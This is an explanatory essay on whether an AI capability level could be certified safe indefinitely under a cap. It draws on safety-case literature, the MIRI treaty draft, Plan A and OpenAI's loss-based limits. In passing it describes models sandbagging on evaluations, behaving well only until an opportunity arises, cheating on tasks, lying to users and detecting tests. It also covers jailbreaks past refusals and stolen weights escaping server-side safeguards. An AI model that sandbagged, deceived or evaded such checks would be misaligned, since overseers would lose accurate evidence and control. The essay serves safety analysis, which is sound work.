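# What Evidence Would Justify Declaring an AI Capability Level Safe to Deploy Indefinitely Under a Cap

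## What it means to certify a frozen AI model for indefinite use

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would impose a cap, which forbids anyone to build or release systems above a stated level of ability but leaves existing systems in use. A cap can set the level directly or through a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. Either way, its supporters have to assume that systems below the cap can stay in use for years, perhaps indefinitely. An indefinite certificate is a declaration that a system can stay in use without an end date. A regulator who issued one would be promising more than a company does when it releases a product, and would need different evidence.

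In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, the justification for a system's safety is largely settled once the system has passed its checks, until someone changes the design (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Lee and colleagues think AI is different because a model's risks change with prompts, further training, surrounding software and the setting in which people use it. The developer of a frozen model has stopped training it, but its risks can still change with the other three.

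Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newest model can break into a hospital's computer network. Testers build a replica of the network, give the model a command line and a fixed limit on how much text it can use to reason, and run it 100 times from scratch. It fails every time. The developer then freezes the model and asks a regulator to let it stay in use indefinitely.

### A model and its surroundings

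A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength, and training consists of adjusting these weights (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, which needs less computation, they train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). A frozen model receives no further training of either kind.

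Hardly anybody uses the weights alone, though. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself is called its scaffold, or harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks an AI can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The 100 failures in the hospital test therefore show how the weights performed under these conditions: one command line, one allowance of text, no memory between runs, and whatever prompt the testers thought of.

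Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. How much effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model, so testers concerned only with amateurs can stop much earlier than testers concerned with an intelligence service. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard in the European Union's code of practice: testers should use state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of likely misusers.

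One successful break-in would have proved that the model can do it, but failures are harder to interpret. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that a model may do far better with a more careful prompt, and that a sufficiently advanced one may be sandbagging, or performing below its real ability on the test. They propose fine-tuning a copy on human demonstrations of the task and testing again. If the copy still fails, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, although they add that researchers don't yet understand well when this method works.

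### Model, system or level

A regulator could certify any of three different things. Here *m* stands for a set of weights and *s* for its surroundings, meaning the scaffold, the safeguards, the users and the part of the world the system acts on.

- Certifying a deployed system means claiming safety for one *m* in one *s*.
- Certifying a frozen model means claiming safety for one *m* in every *s* where it could realistically end up.
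- Certifying a capability level means claiming safety for every *m* that anyone builds at or below the line, in every such *s*.

The level claim is the strongest because it includes the other two claims for every model under the cap, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose a rival company's model is at the same level as the hospital model, with the same overall score, but was trained on more security work and breaks in on its fourth try. This is quite possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI abilities "jagged" because a system can excel at hard tasks and fail at some basic ones, so equal averages can hide very different profiles. A shared level is an even weaker guide to conduct than to ability, because the rival may have trained its model carelessly, left out the misuse filters, or published the weights for anyone to download.

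The number of groups able to build a model at a given level also grows. Developers can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. The same report gives a reported cost of roughly $10,000 for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 this way, excluding pre-training. A level that a handful of firms can reach in the year of the certificate may be within reach of many groups some years later.

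Existing practice mostly does not certify capability levels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that a safety case applies to an individual system, but suggests that regulators could turn what they learn from approved systems into rules for later systems of similar capability. The European code already has a somewhat similar provision. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider may skip independent external evaluation if it can show, partly through comparable benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But someone still has to make that comparison for each new model. If a cap lets everyone build up to the limit without one, it has to rely on the claim that the level itself is safe. A weaker claim is enough if each model still needs approval, because the approvals then provide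 much of the safety.

### What "indefinitely" adds

An ordinary release decision looks ahead over a limited period. Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider identifies and analyses a model's large-scale risks before putting it on the market, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds protections if they are not. The analysis should cover the surrounding software and the computing power available at the time of use, as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". After release, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points, such as when a set time has passed or more users gain access. It also reassesses its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, looking 12 months ahead.

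Writers on safety cases also include an expiry. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example of how long a case might remain valid. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, along with some further training, and must prepare a new case once that buffer is used up. Clymer and colleagues describe a "deployment window", and extending it requires assessing the system again.

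Strike out the end date and the regulator must vouch for users who have not arrived yet and tools that nobody has written. Here is what could make the hospital model succeed three years from now without one changed weight:

- Somebody finds a better prompt, perhaps one that includes a few solved examples.
- Computing gets cheaper, and users give the model a hundred times the allowance of text that the testers gave it.
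- A hobbyist writes a scaffold that keeps notes between runs, splits the break-in into smaller jobs and hands them to copies of the model.
- A second program rates a hundred candidate plans and passes on only the best one.
- New tools appear: an automatic scanner for security holes, say, or a newer model that specialises in network attacks and sits below the cap.
- A criminal publishes a description of a similar break-in, and the model looks it up.
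- Some of the 100 failures were refusals, and users discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal.
- The hospital replaces its software with something weaker than the replica.
- The model was sandbagging, and something in the real network differs from the test.
- Nothing changes except the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 independent tries will fail all of its first 100 about 99 percent of the time. Run a million times by a million customers, it succeeds about 100 times.

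Some changes would help the hospital, which may patch its network or use AI to find security holes before attackers do. So the danger won't necessarily grow, but issuing a certificate with no end date amounts to predicting that it won't, or at least that defences will keep up.

Several items on the list were familiar techniques by 2023. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these enhancements by compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they measured how well a model trained with an amount of computation *C* performed with the enhancement, then estimated *C′*, the training computation a model without it would need to perform as well. The gain is the ratio *C′*/*C*. Asking a model to think step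 by step, which doesn't change the weights, had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Having a separate verifier choose among 100 candidate answers had a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but took about 200 times as much computation to run.

These figures come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. The gains are also often confined to one kind of task. They are still a problem for a cap on training computation. If a prompt that requires no extra training has a gain of 9 on some dangerous task, then a model exactly at the cap performs that task as well as an unaided model trained with nine times the permitted computation. Pre-training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, but far more people can afford to try out prompts and scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a "safety buffer",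 which means starting protective measures at a level of ability below the one that looks hazardous.

The word "indefinite" doesn't settle whether the regulator can revoke the certificate. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously and revoke certification when new evidence undermines it. A revocable certificate is a much more modest claim than an irrevocable one. To issue it, the regulator has to believe that someone will notice the hobbyist's scaffold in time and can still switch the model off. The second condition fails once the weights are on other people's computers.

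### The arguments open to a developer

The usual way to make such a claim is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

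Certifying a model for indefinite use requires a limit on yearly risk rather than total risk. Clymer and colleagues define the safety objective as keeping the probability of catastrophe over the whole deployment window below some threshold, for example 0.1 percent. If the window has no end, the total can stay below the threshold only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. A constant yearly risk *p* adds up to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T* after *T* years, which approaches 1 as *T* grows. At 0.1 percent a year, it reaches almost 10 percent in a century. Buhl and colleagues use a yearly limit in their illustration, where a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. The developer then has to show that the model will meet the limit in year thirty as well as in year one.

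The developer of the hospital model could argue that the model is unable to break in. An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, covers every realistic setting, including one with no restrictions. The red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause the harm, designs safe proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. The argument also assumes that the model will remain incapable however people modify it during the window, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users will be. The hobbyist's scaffold makes both assumptions false. One could say that the testers missed an ability the model already had or that the new tools created it, but the difference doesn't matter to the hospital.

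The developer could instead make a control argument, which concedes that the model has the ability but relies on safeguards such as filters, monitoring and security for the weights. This argument no longer holds if a jailbreak gets past the filters or a budget cut eliminates the monitoring team. If a thief copies the weights, the safeguards that run on the developer's servers don't apply to the stolen copy.

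A developer can also argue that the model could break into systems but reliably won't. Freezing seems to help most with this argument, because the weights determine how the model responds to any given input, though not which inputs it receives. Clymer and colleagues name two ways trustworthiness can fail when inputs vary: distribution shift, where real use differs from the tests (users may collectively spend far more effort on jailbreaks than the evaluators did), and black swans, inputs so rare that no test contained them but common enough to turn up in wide use. A model that behaves well only while it waits for a good opportunity would be worse still, because freezing its weights doesn't control when an opportunity arises. For very powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a last resort, deference to AI advisers who vouch for the system's safety, but the developer would then have to show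 that the advisers can be trusted.

Each of these arguments can stop holding even if the weights don't change. The inability argument lasts longest if the model falls far short of dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to keep a paragraph coherent, as a model so weak that catastrophe is unlikely. A claim that GPT-2's capability level is safe would be easy to defend. They also expect the argument to fail as models become useful, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. A cap meant to preserve the benefits of strong AI would therefore be set at a level where inability is hard to argue, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards or trust.

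### What kinds of evidence could help

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, three of which bear most directly on a frozen model. An evaluation record could show that skilled people tried hard to elicit the dangerous behaviour with the methods of their day and failed. An incident history could show how often real use led to harms or near misses, across far more users and situations than testers would think of, provided somebody noticed and reported them. An understanding of the model's internals could show that the weights lack something the break-in requires, or that the causes of the model's good conduct will persist in new situations.

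For the hospital model, tests and incidents provide evidence only about settings in which somebody has already tried it. Of the three kinds of evidence, only knowledge of the model's internals could, in principle, rule out success with a scaffold first written in the third year. This knowledge is also the hardest to get. Lee and colleagues list the lack of any causal account of how large networks work as one reason traditional safety cases fall short for AI.

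## Two plans to hold AI at a fixed level

Two detailed plans would cap AI without first requiring a causal account of how large networks work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from advancing much beyond its level when the treaty takes effect. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do it safely. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts and then hold it there. Under either plan, people would keep using capable systems for years, so the level at which AI stops has to be safe.

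### What the MIRI draft bans

Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. They would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. OpenAI has since proposed another proxy for capability, pretraining loss. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors can check what it is doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

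| Operations | What applies above this number | Time for 16 H100s to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Developers must report the run first, use only listed techniques and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors | About a week |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | About 73 days |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | About two years |

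Existing models stay in use, including many that nobody could legally train again. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24). Many developers have published their models' weights, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from running those models. But they think governments can still stop people from changing them very much, which is the purpose of the lower limit on further training.

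That limit allows a lot of training, because nobody has to report a run below 10^22 operations. If the hospital model's weights were public, a criminal with 16 H100s could spend a week fine-tuning it on break-ins without telling anyone. The draft restricts prompting even less, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, "such as prompting". But the notes on the research ban mention algorithms used when a model runs, so it is unclear whether the hobbyist's scaffold would be legal.

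### The evidence that current AI is safe to keep

The paper's abstract describes current AI applications as safe, but the support for this is weak. Scher and colleagues write that the performance of existing models indicates how much computing hardware seems safe, at least with the algorithms of mid-2025. Models trained with around 10^22 operations have appeared innocuous so far. As of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. These observations are reasonable, but they come from general experience rather than from trying to elicit dangerous abilities from any particular model.

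Scher and colleagues' case for safety has to rest on today's models being too weak to disempower humanity, whatever the models or their users try. It can't rest on good behaviour, because they describe current models as easy to jailbreak and prone to cheating on tasks and lying to users, and say nobody can predict with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. The case also covers only disempowerment. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so a model that breaks into hospital computer systems might well still count as safe by their standard.

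One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its own plan states the assumption explicitly, writing that models already in wide use "probably won't contribute to a loss of human control", however people combine or configure them. The commenter would therefore leave them running unless somebody points out a mistake. This is the full frozen-model claim, and the only evidence for it is that the models have worked all right in the settings where people have used them so far.

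The judgment also depends on when it is made. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* described a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser on its own for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It worked backwards from security patches that hadn't reached users yet to the holes they were meant to close. If the treaty had taken effect that month, people could have kept GLM 5.3 as an existing model. Scher and colleagues write more generally that if somebody has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control the running of models too, which would be more invasive and might not work. That is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

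They also expect elicitation to improve. The treaty's technical body would watch for this, since somebody might discover a prompting method that makes an old model much better at something critical. The body could then propose lower thresholds for training, tighter rules for chips or a wider ban on research. None of these measures would take the old model out of service. The treaty's executive council would have to amend the treaty to do that, and it could do nothing about copies on private machines too small to count as a cluster.

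The treaty has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, and a country could leave on 12 months' notice if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Researchers working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a years-long record of solving the field's problems, and experts should agree that their methods work for superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are demanding, but they apply only to going above the cap. A model below the cap can stay in use as long as it existed when the treaty took effect.

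### Why the same number allows more each year

A cap on training operations holds ability steady only if the same number of operations keeps producing the same ability, and so far it hasn't. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three every year, as researchers find better algorithms. At that rate, if *C* is the cap, a run at the cap after *t* years achieves what would have taken *C* × 3^*t* operations at the start. After five years the multiplier is 3^5, or 243, so a legal run of 10^24 operations would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 from the year of signing.

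Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against such progress. At a threefold yearly rate, the buffer lasts one year, after which a legal training run can produce a model as good as DeepSeek-V3. After a little over five years, a run of 10^22 operations is enough to produce one. A run of that size takes a week on 16 H100s and needs no approval.

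The coalition could lower the compute limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. To hold AI capability constant for five years, however, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in three days. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

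So they would restrict the research itself. The ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips, while research on particular applications such as drug discovery would stay legal. They also worry about sudden drops in the computation needed, on top of the steady threefold decline. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models use, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold at once. Another jump of that size could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning, and an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less computation.

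Enforcing this sounds harder than counting chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea. Scher and colleagues hope the small number of relevant experts will make it easier. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, and they would rely on interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblower protections.

The figure of 243 may be too high for a world under a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique saves 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the historical progress was of this kind, training efficiency at or below 10^24 operations has improved more slowly than the frontier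 trend implies. A research ban that worked even moderately well would slow it further. But the threefold rate covers only training, so gains from better prompts and scaffolds come on top of it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents its plan as a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the principles behind the deal: gain time by forbidding AI systems to improve one another at runaway speed, publish everything that happens in the data centres that do frontier training, let companies in several countries reach similar levels, and ensure governments can undo the progress if the deal fails.

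Under Plan A, AI keeps improving for about five years, mostly through larger training runs, while the deal holds back new algorithms. Companies can still research new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Once AI reaches the level of top human experts, it stops there until researchers have very high confidence that they can align a superintelligence. In the scenario, this takes another five years. If alignment turned out to be harder, the pause would last longer.

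Plan A would therefore hold AI at a far higher level than the MIRI draft would, and the argument that the AI is unable to do serious harm no longer applies. Top human experts in network security can break into a hospital's network, so an AI at their level can too. Keeping it in use for five years or more means relying on safeguards or on the AI's reluctance to do harm. The plan requires very high confidence in alignment before the pause ends, but the expert-level systems would already have been running throughout the pause. They would also be running on a large scale. Rodriguez and Cox write in their introduction to the plan that it still involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

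### More copies at the same level

A cap on ability doesn't limit how many systems have that ability. Under Plan A, the number of AI chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, works out the consequences from the AI Futures Project's own projections. The world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then about 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034. It reaches roughly 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and roughly 10,000 times that level by 2040.

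Before AI reaches expert level, some of this growth goes into training larger models. Once the level is fixed, more chips mostly mean more copies, or copies that think for longer about each problem. In the middle of the projected range, computing power grows tenfold during a five-year pause. A judgment in 2035 that expert-level AI is safe therefore also has to hold in 2040, when there would be ten times as much of it and ten times as many chances for it to do whatever it might do wrong.

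The MIRI draft has a milder version of the same problem. It allows factories to keep making AI chips but bans research into better ones, and the executive council may limit yearly production to replacements and "modest expansion". These limits would be a sharp change from the present, since Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

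Forethought is mainly worried about what happens if the deal collapses. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems develop better AI systems, which speed up the research further. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this process about five times as fast. On that estimate, if computing power has grown by a factor *K* when the deal fails, the explosion would run 5^(log₁₀ *K*) times as fast as it would have at the start of the deal. That is 25 times as fast if the deal fails in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it fails in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033, or at most a day in 2040. A country that cheats could also use all the algorithms that companies had published but the consortium had forbidden, and by then many more companies and countries would own enough chips to try.

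How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. For someone who thinks an unchecked intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion adds little risk. Forethought contrasts this with a world in which shortages of computing power would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent. In that world, ten years of building data centres could create the danger that the deal was supposed to prevent.

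The AI Futures Project knew about this objection before it published Plan A, which answers it with a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement in reverse. If either side started an intelligence explosion, the other would destroy that side's chips.

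This could fail if detection takes days rather than hours, because by then the explosion may be over, or the cheater may have copied the new model's weights to somewhere safe. Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the strikes. In the nuclear case, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here China would have to attack American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return and gain no advantage in the race. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. Forethought raises the possibility of letting AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also mean trusting AI systems to enforce the cap.

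Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, which would stop chip production and let algorithms improve slowly. It sees good arguments against this. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that reason in strings of numbers, and secret projects could get hold of a new algorithm far more easily than a data centre. Its deciding argument is that governments can add chips later if slow software progress looks unsafe, but would find it very hard to scrap chips that already earn money. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours something similar and thinks that restricting the supply of chips could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. A reply to the comment lists this variant among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

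After the reversal, though, cheaper training is again a problem for a lasting cap. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed number of chips can produce more capable models every year, so somebody has to keep judging whether the new level is safe.

### Whether anyone could stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants to slow development, and one of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Companies would also assess the risks of each new frontier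 model, and the government could block one that was too dangerous. Under a system like this, companies and the government would judge each model as it arrives, so nobody would have to declare a capability level safe indefinitely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for the AI Futures Project that this won't gain enough time. He argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries have to make a deal. In the project's model of AI progress, the waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined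 to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger interim measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable, which Larsen and Dean roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough and would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

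The two sides are partly talking about different things when they discuss infeasibility. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But they argue that governments could verify a joint halt if they wanted one, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent matters more the longer a cap lasts. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by a factor of three every year, in about four years the hidden chips could train whatever the entire stock can train today.

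Lifland names two candidate deals to seek, Plan A and "Plan S", the AI Futures Project's name for the MIRI draft. The version of Plan S that appeals most to the project halts progress for at least three to five years. In the project's discussion, one *AI 2040* author calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Plan A is attractive because AI at the level of top experts could do much of the remaining research on alignment. Scher and colleagues are sceptical. The systems would have to be either trustworthy already or contained well enough that people could get honest work out of them, and it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They may also not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and making them more capable makes them more dangerous. The plans also differ on secrecy. MIRI's treaty would make it illegal to publish or teach banned research,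 while Plan A requires companies to publish. When asked about tighter restrictions, the author in the discussion was open to them but worried that they would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases.

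## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

A cap on training computation allows better models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed avoiding this problem by measuring how well a model has learned to predict text by the end of pre-training, however much computation that took (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considers this much better than measuring computation alone, since so much recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

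### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and what counts is how probable it considered "chocolate" as the next one. Repeat this for each token, take the negative natural logarithm of every probability, and find the average:

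*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *L* is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e*^*L*.

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is 1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6. The model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same three words 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, for a loss of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9.

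The test text has to be new to the model, because a model can perfectly predict text it has memorised even if it is not capable. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff saying they have found no better test and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

### Why loss might track intelligence

Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A good compression scheme needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store a token to which the model assigned probability *p*, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into fewer bits. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of that intelligence.

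He also argues that models soon get nearly everything right on any particular benchmark, whereas OpenAI has used the same kind of measure for years and has seen new abilities appear after it fell. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the losses OpenAI published and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The percentages below are *e*^−*L*, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

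| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Models current in November 2026 | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared in quick succession in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the model assigns the correct token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what these abilities will be and says developers may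 not be testing for them today.

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after developers had found the abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This leaves a large gap in the case for any particular limit. A loss of 0.80 may be a safe place to stop, but somebody has to test models with that loss to find out.

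Nobody can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero. Nobody knows where that floor is, which also makes the scale hard to interpret. KIberblick notes that close to the floor, small improvements in loss would correspond to large jumps. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13 percent of a model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but more than half if the floor is 0.65. A safety margin that looks small to a regulator could therefore be large or almost nonexistent.

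### Limits with conditions for crossing them

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set another. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the main current methods for checking alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for holes in the safety cases, before they first use such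 models.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ", and say OpenAI's pause in September shows the disadvantage of being cautious alone.

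The proposal leaves the most contentious decisions for later. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman don't give a number either, and that they don't say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't. Several OpenAI employees responded to criticism like Davidmanheim's by saying that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

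Somebody would also have to decide when developers had reached a milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. He adds that if companies keep researching better algorithms while they wait, progress will build up under a limit, and they or a country that steals the algorithms could use it all at once. Forethought raised a similar worry about chips under Plan A.

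Pachocki is proposing a series of pauses, which is much less than a permanent cap. But each pause still requires a judgment that people can monitor the models that stay in use well enough with existing methods. Pretraining loss is poor evidence for that because it is measured before post-training, which greatly affects how readable and honest a model's written reasoning is.

### Anthropic's reply

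Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in early December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return, which also falls over time. He considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

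His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his figures. The last column shows Anthropic's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
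| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
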